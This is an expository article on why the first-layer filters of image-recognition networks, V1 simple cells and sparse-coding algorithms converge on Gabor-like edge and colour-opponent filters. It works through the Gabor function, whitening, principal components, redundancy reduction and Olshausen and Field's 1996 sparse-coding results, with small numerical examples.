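# Why first-layer vision features converge on Gabor-like edge and colour filters

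## What a first-layer filter is and which shapes recur

Artificial neural networks that recognise objects in photographs process an image in layers, and the first layer works directly on the pixels. Each of its units computes a weighted sum of the pixel values in a small window, and the unit's set of weights is called a filter. The weights start out random and change during training, but the training procedure does not prescribe a pattern for them. Many filters still end up in one of two forms. Some are striped patches at a particular angle, which respond to edges and closely resemble a mathematical function called the Gabor function. Others are soft blobs that compare one colour with another. Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes, respond to much the same striped patterns. Certain algorithms that search for an efficient way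 to encode photographs, without using labels, also produce similar striped patterns.

The first layer is the easiest part of a network to inspect, so it is a good place to test whether the features inside networks have meanings people can understand.

### Patches, filters and convolution

A digital colour image stores the amounts of red, green and blue for each pixel, so a square of 11 by 11 pixels holds 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 numbers. Listed in one column, these numbers form a vector **p** with 363 entries, or a point in 363-dimensional space. The order of the entries doesn't affect the statistics, as long as every patch uses the same order (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, *Natural Image Statistics*, 2009). The patch size comes from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose 96 first-layer filters each have 11 × 11 × 3 weights. *GaborNet* (Alekseev and Bobe, 2019) reproduces these filters as small pictures.

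A first-layer filter is a second vector **w** of the same length. Its response to a patch is the dot product of the two:

$$s=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p}=\sum_{i=1}^{363} w_i\,p_i$$

Among all patches of the same overall strength (vector length), the one proportional to **w** gives the largest response, so a filter acts as a template. The template with light and dark exchanged gives the most negative response, and a patch at right angles to **w** in the 363-dimensional space gives zero.

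Networks usually pass *s* through a simple nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. Vision scientists call the same operation half-wave rectification and use it because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Rectification discards the negative half of the dot product's range. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that two rectified units with opposite weights together carry the same information as one linear unit.

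Convolution means applying one filter at every position of the image. The filter slides across, and at each place (*x*, *y*) the weighted sum becomes one pixel of an output image:

$$O(x,y)=\sum_{a}\sum_{b} w(a,b)\,I(x+a,\,y+b)$$

Strictly, a mathematical convolution rotates the filter by 180 degrees, but the distinction hardly matters for learned weights. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so it needs only one vertical-edge filter for the whole image. Neurons in the visual cortex don't share weights this way, and each responds to its own part of the visual field.

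### Receptive fields and the Gabor function

A neuron's receptive field is the small region of the visual field in which light can change the neuron's firing. The term can also mean the pattern of light within that region that drives the neuron hardest. For a unit in the first layer of a network, the receptive field is the window of pixels and the weights on those pixels.

Researchers can read a network's weights directly, but physiologists have to estimate a neuron's, typically by reverse correlation. They show the animal random noise, record the spikes, and average the noise images that elicited a spike. The average is the best linear description of the cell, but it is incomplete because real neurons have thresholds and saturate when the input is strong. With such methods, physiologists found that cells in the retina and in the relay station behind it, the lateral geniculate nucleus, mostly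 have round receptive fields, with a centre and a surrounding ring of opposite sign. Many V1 neurons, the *simple cells*, have elongated regions of excitation and inhibition side by side, and so respond best to structure at one orientation.

Describing such a field also requires the idea of spatial frequency, the number of light–dark cycles per unit of distance. A grating of broad stripes has a low spatial frequency, and a grating of fine stripes has a high one. The finest vertical or horizontal grating on a pixel grid alternates at every pixel, which gives one cycle per two pixels. A pure grating has an exact frequency and orientation but no location, because it fills the whole image, whereas a single bright pixel has an exact location but no particular frequency.

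The Gabor function lies between these extremes. It is a grating multiplied by a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve, which fades the stripes out away from the centre. In the form that Mély and Serre (2016) give in their review *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, the weight at position (*x*, *y*) is

$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2+\gamma^2v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi u}{\lambda}+\varphi\right)$$

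$$u=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\qquad v=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$$

The angle θ sets the direction in which the brightness oscillates. The stripes run at right angles to it, so θ = 0 gives vertical stripes. The wavelength λ is the width of one full cycle in pixels, and the spatial frequency is 1/λ. The width σ of the Gaussian determines how many cycles are visible before the pattern fades. The aspect ratio γ stretches the envelope along the stripes when it is smaller than one. The phase φ shifts the stripes underneath the envelope. At φ = 0 a bright stripe sits between two dark ones, which suits a line. At φ = −π/2 one side is bright and the other dark, which suits an edge. The last two parameters give the position of the centre.

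Engineers used Gabor functions long before networks learned them. A typical hand-designed filter bank, which Alekseev and Bobe take as a starting point, combines five wavelengths from 4 to 16 pixels with eight orientations. It sets σ to about half a wavelength, so each filter has only a couple of visible stripes.

Location and frequency trade off against each other. Narrowing the envelope pins down where a pattern lies, and the filter then responds to a wider range of frequencies and orientations. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with a Gabor function that accepts only a small range of orientations; it has to be long to do so. (Their formula omits the factor 2 in front of σ², so a width in their convention is √2 times the width in the formula above. Fitted widths from different papers need that check before anyone compares them.)

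A very small example shows the arithmetic. Take θ = 0, φ = −π/2, λ = 4, σ = 1 and γ = 1, on a grid of 3 by 3 grey pixels with the origin in the middle. The cosine becomes a sine, which equals −1, 0 and 1 in the three columns, and the Gaussian scales each entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.368&0&0.368\\-0.607&0&0.607\\-0.368&0&0.368\end{pmatrix}$$

This is a vertical odd-phase filter. With black as 0 and white as 1, a vertical edge with a black left column and a white right column gives 0.368 + 0.607 + 0.368, or about 1.34. The middle column has zero weight. A horizontal edge and uniform grey both give exactly zero, because each row is a single shade and the weights within it cancel. Swapping black and white in the vertical edge gives −1.34, which rectification turns into zero. The filter responds less strongly to a 45-degree edge that brightens towards the right, which gives about 0.97.

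The example also shows how loose the term "Gabor-like" can be, because on this coarse grid the weights are identical to those of the slope (first derivative) of a Gaussian. The ambiguity remains at finer resolution. Mély and Serre report that Gaussian derivatives give an excellent fit to cortical receptive fields. A good Gabor fit therefore establishes that a filter is oriented, localised and limited in frequency, but not that the Gabor formula is the true law behind it.

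### Colour opponency

A colour filter has three planes of weights, one each for red, green and blue. If the planes are identical, the filter measures brightness and would work equally well on a grey image. A colour-opponent filter gives weights of different signs to different colours. Suppose the weights at every pixel are −1 for red, −1 for green and +2 for blue. Any shade of grey gives zero, since grey has equal amounts of all three. Pure blue gives +2 per pixel, and yellow, which is red plus green, gives −2. This filter compares blue with yellow and has no orientation.

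The eye and brain have a similar arrangement. The retina has three types of cone, sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths, and the lateral geniculate nucleus combines their signals into two contrasts, red against green and blue against yellow. Mély and Serre distinguish two classes of colour-sensitive cell. A *single-opponent* cell is excited by one colour in the centre of its receptive field and inhibited by the opposite colour in the surround, so it is only weakly selective for orientation. A *double-opponent* cell adds opposition across space, so it can respond to an oriented boundary between, say, red and green areas.

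### Principal components, whitening and kurtosis

Much of the explanation of these shapes concerns the statistics of patches and repeatedly uses three tools. All three apply to quantities whose mean has already been subtracted.

The **principal components** of a collection of patches are the directions in which the patches vary most. The first is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix *C*, which lists how each pair of pixel values varies together:

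$$C\,\mathbf{e}_k=d_k\,\mathbf{e}_k,\qquad C=E[\mathbf{p}\,\mathbf{p}^{\top}]$$

Here *E* stands for the average over patches, and *d*ₖ is the variance along component **e**ₖ. In photographs, the covariance of two pixels depends on how far apart they are and hardly at all on where in the patch they lie. This implies that the components are sinusoidal gratings that fill the patch. Hyvärinen and colleagues computed them for grey patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The first few look like coarse edge detectors, but most of the later ones have no orientation or recognisable structure. Many components also have nearly the same variance, so any mixture of them serves equally well. As a result, ten random samples of patches produced ten visibly different versions of the 100th component. The space spanned by the first *n* components is much better determined than the individual components.

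**Whitening** rescales the data so that no direction has more variance than any other and no two coordinates are correlated. One way is to divide each principal component by its standard deviation:

$$z_k=\frac{\mathbf{e}_k\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad E[\mathbf{z}\,\mathbf{z}^{\top}]=\text{identity matrix}$$

There are infinitely many ways to whiten, because rotating white data leaves it white. Decorrelation alone therefore cannot single out one set of filters.

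**Excess kurtosis** captures something that variances and correlations miss, the weight of the tails of a distribution:

$$\kappa=\frac{E[s^4]}{(E[s^2])^2}-3$$

A Gaussian variable has κ = 0. A response that is always +1 or −1 has κ = −2. A response that is zero nine times out of ten, and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance, has *E*[*s*²] = *E*[*s*⁴] = 0.1 and so κ = 10 − 3 = 7. High kurtosis is a sign that a filter responds weakly to most patches and strongly to a few.

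### Why the first layer can be viewed as pictures

A first-layer filter has one weight for each pixel value, so its 363 weights can be displayed as a colour image of 11 by 11 pixels, with mid-grey representing zero. The stripes are visible without further analysis. But Hyvärinen and colleagues caution that looking at a filter is usually not enough to know what it does to an image, and that one also needs to know which frequencies it passes and which it weakens.

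Each second-layer weight multiplies the output of a first-layer unit instead of a pixel value. A layer that follows 96 filters may take in 96 numbers at each position, whereas a picture has three. Mély and Serre call weights of this kind a "generalized receptive field". The nonlinearity between layers prevents one from multiplying the weight matrices together to recover an equivalent filter on pixels, as one could if every layer were linear. Which first-layer units are active depends on the image, so the pattern of pixels that a deeper unit is sensitive to also changes with the image, and no single picture represents it.

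### Different goals, similar filters

V1, sparse-coding algorithms and image classifiers such as AlexNet all develop localised, oriented filters, though they serve different purposes. V1 provides input to the rest of an animal's visual system. A sparse-coding algorithm learns to reconstruct each image from a few active components. A classifier is trained to name the object in a photograph, and its objective has no term that rewards edges, localised weights or sparse activity.

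Common input alone cannot explain why such different processes produce similar filters. Principal component analysis of the same photographs yields gratings that span the entire patch rather than localised filters. An explanation has to identify which property of images matters and how these processes all come to depend on it.

The literature often conflates three questions about what recurs. The first is whether *single filters* match, so that a filter in one network has a near-copy in another network or in the cortex. The second is whether *sets of filters* cover the same directions in the space of patches, whatever the individual filters look like. For example, the small filter above and its horizontal counterpart form one pair, and adding and subtracting them gives a second pair of diagonal filters. No filter in one pair matches a filter in the other, since the cosine of the angle between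 them is at most 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. But both pairs span the same plane, so the responses of either pair determine those of the other. With large sets, comparing spans reveals little, because any 363 independent filters span every possible patch. A more useful comparison is how strongly each set as a whole responds along each principal component.

Two filter banks can have the same span without being equally easy for people to interpret. Replacing forty Gabor filters with forty random mixtures of them makes their pictures illegible but almost certainly leaves their span unchanged. Even a legible picture gives limited information. The weights of the vertical filter show which patch produces its strongest response, but a response of 0.97 could come from a diagonal edge at full contrast or a vertical edge at 73 per cent contrast. The picture also doesn't show how later layers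 use the response.

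## Oriented cells and redundancy reduction, 1959 to 1992

Physiologists found striped filters in the brain decades before anyone trained a network on photographs. In *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959), Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cortical neurons while shining spots of light on the cat's retinas. Their larger survey, *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), covered 303 cells in 40 anaesthetised cats. They published a study of monkey cortex in 1968.

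Hubel and Wiesel found no cortical cell with the round centre-and-ring layout of the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus. In 233 of the 303 cells, which they called simple cells, straight parallel boundaries separated the excitatory regions from the inhibitory ones. They sorted 116 of these by the arrangement of their regions. Seventeen had just two regions side by side and responded best to an edge. The other 99 had a central strip with a flank on each side, and most responded best to a narrow bar. The two layouts correspond to the odd and even phases of the Gabor function. Turning the bar by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Diffuse light had little or no effect, so excitation and inhibition nearly cancelled, much as the weights of the small vertical filter above sum to zero.

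Hubel and Wiesel called a cell simple partly because they could predict its responses from a map of its regions. They could not do this for the remaining 70 cells, which they called complex. One of them responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in its receptive field, which no single weighted sum of pixels could do. First-layer filters therefore resemble the simple cells, not V1 as a whole.

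### The Gabor model

Dennis Gabor introduced his functions in 1946 to describe signals in time. Marčelja proposed in 1980 that simple cells have receptive fields of this form, and Daugman generalised the proposal to two dimensions in 1985. The proposal was attractive partly because no filter can jointly localise position and spatial frequency more precisely than a Gabor function.

In one dimension, take a grating of frequency *f*₀ under a Gaussian envelope of width σ. It is convenient to write the grating as a complex exponential, which combines a cosine and a sine:

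$$g(x)=e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,e^{2\pi i f_0x}$$

The energy of this signal, |*g*|², has a standard deviation of Δx = σ/√2 in position. Its Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each frequency in the signal, is another Gaussian centred on *f*₀, and the energy there has a standard deviation of Δf = 1/(2√2 πσ). The width σ cancels from the product:

$$\Delta x\,\Delta f=\frac{1}{4\pi}$$

The two-dimensional Gabor function has the smallest possible product of spreads along the two position axes and two frequency axes, 1/(16π²). Strictly, this applies to the complex function, which corresponds to a pair of real filters a quarter of a cycle apart in phase. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, cites evidence from Pollen and Ronner that neighbouring simple cells form such pairs.

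The best-known test of the model used cat neurons. Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987), in *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, showed 36 simple cells drifting gratings, with frequencies and orientations drawn in random order from a 16 by 16 grid. Jones and Palmer (1987) then fitted Gabor functions both to these frequency responses and to separate maps of the cells' responses across space. The functions fitted every cell's spatial map well, and the remaining error had no spatial structure and was statistically indistinguishable from random error. The errors in the frequency fits were also small and unstructured, but they could not be tested as rigorously. Most parameters agreed closely between the two datasets, as expected if the cells sum light linearly. The phases were spread evenly, so the cells did not divide neatly into edge detectors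 and line detectors.

Other measurements did depart from the Gabor formula. Field reports that Hawken and Parker, in a detailed study of monkey cells, found frequency tuning that is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic axis. A Gabor function's tuning is symmetric on a linear axis, so it doesn't fully fit the tuning they measured.

The uncertainty bound also explains less than it first appears to, because it concerns only the filters and would hold even if the world consisted of random dots. Field illustrated this with two artificial images. In the first, about 1 per cent of the pixels were bright dots scattered at random. A code that lists single pixels needs only that 1 per cent of its values, whereas almost every grating in a Fourier transform has a nonzero strength. The second image was a sum of ten gratings, so the Fourier transform needs only ten of its 65,536 values, while the pixel code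 needs a high proportion of its pixels. Gabor functions suit neither image particularly well. A filter's efficiency depends on the images it has to encode, so an explanation has to start from those images.

### Redundancy in natural images

Attneave in 1954 and Barlow in 1961 proposed that sensory systems exploit the predictability of their input. Barlow's suggestion was that early vision recodes images so that its neurons don't repeat what other neurons already signal. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, reviews the idea and gives it a quantitative form. If messages carry *H* bits of information on average, and the same symbols could carry at most *H*ₘₐₓ, the redundancy is

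$$R=1-\frac{H}{H_{\max}}$$

Each character of written English, chosen from 26 letters and a space, could carry log₂ 27 ≈ 4.76 bits. Some letters are much more common than others, which reduces the figure to 4.03 bits. Claude Shannon also accounted for letters' dependence on their neighbours and estimated about 1.4 bits. Written English is therefore roughly 70 per cent redundant, mostly because of this dependence. Television engineers in the 1950s estimated that natural images were well over 90 per cent redundant.

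In a discussion he calls heuristic, Atick gives several reasons why an animal might benefit from removing redundancy. One is that there is a bottleneck in how much information people can take in. The photoreceptors of the human eye collect more than 5 million bits per second, while experiments on perception and reading suggest that people take in about 40 to 50. Another is that removing redundancy can help with learning. If neurons signal statistically independent events, the brain can calculate how often any two should coincide by chance, and so notice when they coincide more often.

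The principle had an early success in the blowfly, in a case that involved no correlations. Laughlin measured how often different contrasts occur in woodland and lakeside scenes. A neuron with a limited number of distinguishable response levels uses them all equally often if its response curve follows the cumulative distribution of those contrasts. He recorded from the large monopolar cells of the fly's eye and found that their response curve closely matched this prediction.

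For larger patterns, one needs to know how pixels depend on each other. Field photographed six scenes without buildings or roads in England and Greece, digitised them at 256 by 256 pixels, and computed the amplitude of the gratings at each spatial frequency *f*. Amplitude fell roughly as 1/*f* in all six, so power, the square of amplitude, fell roughly as 1/*f*².

This is the pattern one would expect if scenes have similar contrast at every scale. In the two-dimensional frequency plane, the gratings of frequency *f* lie on a circle with circumference 2π*f*. With power *k*/*f*², the total over one octave (a doubling of frequency) is

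$$\int_{f}^{2f}\frac{k}{u^2}\,2\pi u\,du=2\pi k\ln 2$$

The result does not depend on *f*, so every octave holds the same energy, and moving closer to the scene or further away leaves the spectrum unchanged. Field regarded 1/*f* as a rough average and named a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions. He also warned that six images could not prove anything.

### From the spectrum to a centre-surround filter

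The power spectrum contains the same information as the covariance between pixels at each separation. It describes only pairs of pixels, and statisticians call such quantities second-order statistics. Atick treats image patches as Gaussian variables with covariance matrix *C* and looks for a matrix *W* of linear filters, one per row, whose outputs are independent. For Gaussian variables, independence is the same as zero correlation. His problem reduces to minimising

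$$E(W)=\operatorname{tr}(WCW^{\top})-\rho\,\log\det(W^{\top}W)$$

The first term is the total variance of the outputs. The second prevents the filters from shrinking to zero or becoming copies of each other, either of which would lose information, and the constant ρ sets its weight. If every position uses the same filter, the problem separates into one small problem for each frequency. Writing *S*(*f*) for the power spectrum, one minimises |*W*(*f*)|²*S*(*f*) − ρ log|*W*(*f*)|². Setting the derivative with respect to |*W*(*f*)|² to zero gives

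$$|W(f)|=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{S(f)}}\;\propto\; f\quad\text{when } S(f)\propto\frac{1}{f^2}$$

This filter whitens the image by amplifying the weakest frequencies most. It would work badly in a real eye, because fine detail is faint in natural images and the filter would amplify the noise there most. Atick and Redlich (1990), in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, therefore included noise in the optimisation. Their theory reduces to Barlow's redundancy reduction when there is no noise, but leads to very different filters when there is. They report agreement with measured retinal responses at all signal-to-noise ratios.

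A simplified filter, not their full solution, is enough to show the effect. Let the noise have the same power *n* at every frequency. The best linear estimate of the signal multiplies each frequency by *S*/(*S* + *n*), which is close to one where the signal dominates and close to zero where the noise does. Whitening the signal and then applying this factor, with *S* = 1/*f*², gives

$$|W(f)|=\frac{1}{\sqrt{S}}\cdot\frac{S}{S+n}=\frac{f}{1+nf^2}$$

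The gain rises in proportion to *f* at low frequencies, peaks at *f* = 1/√*n*, where signal and noise have equal power, and then falls. With *n* = 0.01, the peak is at *f* = 10. At *f* = 40 the gain is 2.4, whereas the noiseless formula gives 40. In dimmer light, the random arrival of photons makes the noise larger relative to the signal, so the peak moves to a lower frequency. With *n* = 1, it is at *f* = 1.

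Real eyes change in the same direction. In the cat and monkey measurements that Atick reproduces, sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequencies in bright light, and the decline towards low frequencies disappears as the light dims. *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (Atick and Redlich, 1992) extends the theory to human contrast sensitivity. It predicts that the lowest contrast a person can detect hardly depends on the light level at low spatial frequencies, and that sensitivity at high frequencies grows with the square root of the light level.

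The filter's spatial shape follows from its gain curve. The gain is zero at zero frequency, so the weights sum to zero and uniform light produces no response. The gain depends on frequency but not on orientation, so if the filter does not shift gratings sideways, its weights are circularly symmetric. A round region of positive weights in the centre must then have negative weights around it, as in the centre-surround receptive field of the retina.

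The agreement is impressive for a calculation that starts from photographs, but not everyone accepts what it implies about the retina. Graham, Chandler and Field (2006), in *Can the theory of "whitening" explain the center-surround properties*, argue that the literature has combined two distinct hypotheses about how the retina flattens the spectrum. A tuning curve recorded from one cell also gives only indirect evidence about correlations between cells, because inferring them requires assumptions about how similar the cells are and how far apart they are.

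### Why second-order statistics cannot yield Gabor filters

The theory that works for the retina produces round filters, not the striped ones found in simple cells. Atick expected this limit, writing that predicting cortical processing would require regularities more complex than pairwise correlation. The limit comes from the mathematics of covariance and applies to any method that uses only covariance, including principal component analysis.

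Suppose that the covariance of two pixels at positions *x* and *x*′ depends only on the distance between them, as *c*(*x* − *x*′). Multiplying this covariance matrix by a grating gives

$$\sum_{x'}c(x-x')\,e^{2\pi i f x'}=\Big(\sum_{d}c(d)\,e^{-2\pi i f d}\Big)e^{2\pi i f x}$$

The bracket does not depend on *x*, so the result is the original grating multiplied by a constant. The grating is therefore an eigenvector, and the constant is the power at its frequency. The calculation is exact for an image that wraps around at its edges and approximate for an ordinary patch. A complex exponential has the same magnitude at every pixel, which explains why principal components cover the whole patch.

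A Gabor function cannot be an eigenvector under these conditions. The uncertainty bound means that a localised filter contains a range of frequencies, and these have different power in natural images. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix strengthens its low frequencies more than its high ones, so the result is a blurrier pattern rather than a scaled copy of the filter. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, found no localised components in 8 by 8 patches. A few looked oriented, but only because they consisted of a small number of low-frequency gratings.

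Whitening fails for a different reason, the freedom to rotate its outputs. If the outputs **z** = *W***p** are white and *U* is any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), then

$$E[(U\mathbf{z})(U\mathbf{z})^{\top}]=U\,E[\mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^{\top}]\,U^{\top}=UU^{\top}=I$$

so *UW* whitens the patches equally well. Atick's objective *E* has the same value for *W* and *UW*, because *U* cancels from both of its terms.

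Two pixels are enough to see this. Give each a variance of 1 and let their correlation be 0.9, a plausible value for neighbours in a photograph. (Atick uses the same example with an unspecified correlation.) The covariance matrix and its eigenvalues are

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad d_1=1+0.9=1.9,\quad d_2=1-0.9=0.1$$

The first eigenvector is the normalised sum (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/√2 and the second is the normalised difference (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/√2. Most of the variance is in the sum, since the pixels usually brighten and darken together. Whitening divides each by its standard deviation, so the gains are 1/√1.9 ≈ 0.73 for the sum and 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.16 for the difference:

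$$z_1=0.513\,p_1+0.513\,p_2,\qquad z_2=2.236\,p_1-2.236\,p_2$$

One filter measures average brightness and the other measures contrast. Now combine them as *y*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *y*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2, which is an orthogonal transformation:

$$y_1=1.944\,p_1-1.218\,p_2,\qquad y_2=-1.218\,p_1+1.944\,p_2$$

Each of these filters gives one pixel a positive weight and its neighbour a smaller negative weight, like a centre-surround cell reduced to two pixels. The variance of *y*₁ is 1.944² + 1.218² − 2 × 0.9 × 1.944 × 1.218, which equals 1 up to rounding, and by symmetry *y*₂ has the same variance. Their covariance is −2 × 1.944 × 1.218 + 0.9 × (1.944² + 1.218²), which is zero. Rotating the original outputs by 30 degrees instead gives filters with weights (1.56, −0.67) and (1.68, −2.19), whose outputs are equally white even though the filters have no obvious interpretation.

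Whitening leaves more freedom in the choice of filters as the patch grows. An 8 by 8 patch has 64 pixels, so a square set of filters has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. Whitening imposes 2,080 independent conditions, 64 on the variances and 2,016 on the covariances between pairs of outputs. The filters can therefore change in 2,016 independent ways while keeping the outputs white. The solutions include sets of localised, oriented filters, sets of gratings and sets of shapeless mixtures. Atick derived centre-surround filters by also requiring the same filter at every position and no sideways shift of the gratings. Even if a trained classifier turned out to whiten its input, that would not explain why its filters look like edges.

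More data would not remove the ambiguity. If images were Gaussian, no statistic of any order could favour one set of filters over another, because independent Gaussian variables with equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation. Some property of natural images that a Gaussian model omits must therefore single out Gabor-like filters.

Olshausen and Field identified the alignment of phases as part of the structure that covariances miss. An edge is a sum of gratings that all change from dark to light at the same place. Shifting each grating sideways by a random amount destroys the edge but doesn't change the power spectrum, and therefore doesn't change the covariances. They also showed the limits of pairwise statistics using an image of squiggly lines. They synthesised a new image that matched the joint distribution of every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, which contains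 more information than the covariances, but the lines did not appear. When they instead matched the joint distribution of the nine pixels in each 3 by 3 block, the new image did have local oriented structure. Any two points of equal brightness could lie on a line, whatever its direction, so at least a third point is needed to tell whether they do.

Field had already found in 1987 that simple-cell filters exploit structure of this kind. He encoded his six photographs with banks of Gabor filters and varied their bandwidth, the range of frequencies that each filter accepted. The total variance of the responses stayed about the same, but a small share of the filters carried the most variance when bandwidths were between about 0.5 and 1.5 octaves. These values agree well with measurements from simple cells. Such a code converts correlations between pixels into a predictable pattern of activity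 without reducing overall redundancy. At any moment, a few filters respond strongly and most are nearly silent.

However, Field chose the Gabor family in advance and compared only its members and a logarithmic variant. His result shows that filters like those of simple cells concentrate the response well, but not that a search without any assumption about shape would find them. Olshausen and Field carried out that search in the 1990s by making sparse activity the goal of learning.

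## Sparse coding and independent component analysis, 1996 to 1997

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field dropped Field's assumption that the filters are Gabor functions. Their algorithm starts from random patterns and can change every pixel in them. It adjusts the patterns to reproduce each image patch accurately using only a few of them.

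### The model and its cost

Olshausen and Field describe a patch *I* as a weighted sum of patterns, which they call basis functions:

$$I(x,y)=\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The basis functions φᵢ are the same for all patches, but the coefficients *a*ᵢ vary. Unlike a filter, which turns a patch into a number, a basis function is multiplied by its coefficient to give a contribution to the patch.

The algorithm minimises the cost

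$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, with a weight λ and a constant σ that sets the scale of the coefficients. (The penalty function *S* is unrelated to the power spectrum *S*(*f*) above.) Olshausen and Field tried |*x*|, log(1 + *x*²) and −exp(−*x*²) as penalties and got qualitatively similar results.

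Each of these penalties is lower when the activity is concentrated in fewer coefficients. Suppose the squares of two coefficients add up to 1. If one is 1 and the other is 0, the logarithmic penalty is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If both are 0.71, it is 2 ln 1.5 ≈ 0.81. For |*x*|, the penalties are 1 and 1.41. A squared penalty would be 1 in both cases, so it would favour neither.

Entropy connects sparse coding to Barlow's redundancy reduction. Coefficients depend on each other whenever their joint entropy is less than the sum of their individual entropies. A code that preserves the information in the image keeps the joint entropy fixed, so lowering the individual entropies reduces the dependence. A sparse coefficient, which is usually near zero and occasionally large, has lower entropy than a Gaussian one with the same variance.

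### Inferring the coefficients and learning the basis

Training alternates between two steps. For each patch, the algorithm holds the basis functions still and lets the coefficients settle according to

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=b_i-\sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j-\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\,S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

$$b_i=\sum_{x,y}\phi_i(x,y)\,I(x,y),\qquad C_{ij}=\sum_{x,y}\phi_i(x,y)\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

(λ absorbs the factor of 2 from differentiating the square.) The input *b*ᵢ is the dot product of the patch with the basis function, like the response of a first-layer filter. The sum over *j* subtracts whatever the active basis functions already account for, in proportion to their overlap *C*ᵢⱼ with function *i*. The last term pushes the coefficient towards zero.

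The coefficients can be calculated by hand when the basis functions have length 1 and don't overlap, σ = 1 and the penalty is |*x*|. A positive coefficient then settles at *b*ᵢ − λ, and any coefficient whose input is smaller than λ in magnitude settles at zero. With λ = 0.2, an input of 1 gives a coefficient of 0.8, and an input of 0.15 gives a coefficient of 0. The logarithmic penalty shrinks weak coefficients by a larger proportion than strong ones, but doesn't set them exactly to zero.

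After a batch of patches, the algorithm changes the basis functions a little:

$$\Delta\phi_i(x,y)=\eta\,\big\langle a_i\,\big[I(x,y)-\hat I(x,y)\big]\big\rangle$$

Here *Î* is the reconstruction, η is a small learning rate and the angle brackets denote an average over patches. Each basis function moves towards the part of the image that the reconstruction missed, in proportion to its activity. Much of this error arises because the penalty suppressed small coefficients, so learning leads to basis functions whose small coefficients can be removed with little damage to the image.

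Doubling every basis function and halving every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but reduces the penalty, so under the objective as written the basis functions would grow without limit. Olshausen and Field prevent this by adjusting the length of each basis function during training so that all coefficients keep the same variance. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, concedes that this step is "rather ad hoc". Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, say it is needed because the 1996 algorithm uses only the single best set of coefficients for each patch and ignores the range of other sets that could also have produced it. Their own learning rule has an extra term that accounts for this range, and it needs no separate rescaling.

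### The 1996 experiment

The training images were ten 512 by 512 pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Olshausen and Field first passed them through a filter that whitened them and removed the highest frequencies. Without whitening, the squared error would have depended mostly on the low frequencies, which carry most of the variance. Removing the highest frequencies eliminated artefacts of the rectangular pixel grid.

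They then trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, using the logarithmic penalty. The functions started from random values, changed after every 100 patches, and became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. Each patch had 256 pixels, but filtering out the finest detail had left fewer than 256 meaningful dimensions.

The vast majority of the resulting functions were localised, oriented and selective for a band of spatial frequencies. The low-frequency functions were not localised and spread over more of the patch. Together, the functions covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves and their average length was 1.3 times their width. Olshausen and Field considered this reasonably similar to simple cells, for which they cite a bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of about 2.

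Training also made the code sparser. With a reconstruction error of 10 per cent of the image variance, the kurtosis of the coefficients rose from 7.0 for the random starting functions to 20 for the learned ones, and their entropy fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. The starting value of 7.0 shows that the penalty produces heavy-tailed coefficients even when the basis functions are random, so high kurtosis alone is poor evidence that a basis suits its images. The increase during training is a better measure.

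Olshausen and Field tested whether the algorithm would produce Gabor-like functions whatever images it received. They ran it on three artificial datasets built from known components: sparse, independently active pixels; sparse combinations of gratings that filled the image; and overlapping Gabor functions. It recovered the right components each time, so localisation and orientation are not built into the method.

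Principal component analysis, by contrast, produced components that looked identical for natural images and for edgeless noise with the same amplitude spectrum but random phases.

### Why sparsity favours local, oriented functions

Most patches have no edge at a given position and angle. An edge is also narrow in one direction and long in the other. A basis function of the same shape can therefore represent many pixels with one coefficient and stay inactive for most patches.

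Suppose that after whitening, a short contour is a line of eight pixels of value 1 on a background of zeros. A code that uses single pixels needs eight coefficients of 1, so its |*x*| penalty is 8. Two basis functions with unit norm that each cover half the line need coefficients of 2, for a total penalty of 4. A single function with unit norm that covers the whole line has weights of 1/√8 and needs a coefficient of √8, for a penalty of about 2.83. A grating that fills the patch has stripes where the image is blank, so a code made of gratings needs many of them to cancel the unwanted stripes.

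By this arithmetic, longer functions give a sparser code if contours in photographs stay straight over that length. But real contours bend, so a very long straight function would match few of them, and a limited set of functions can't include one for every possible curve.

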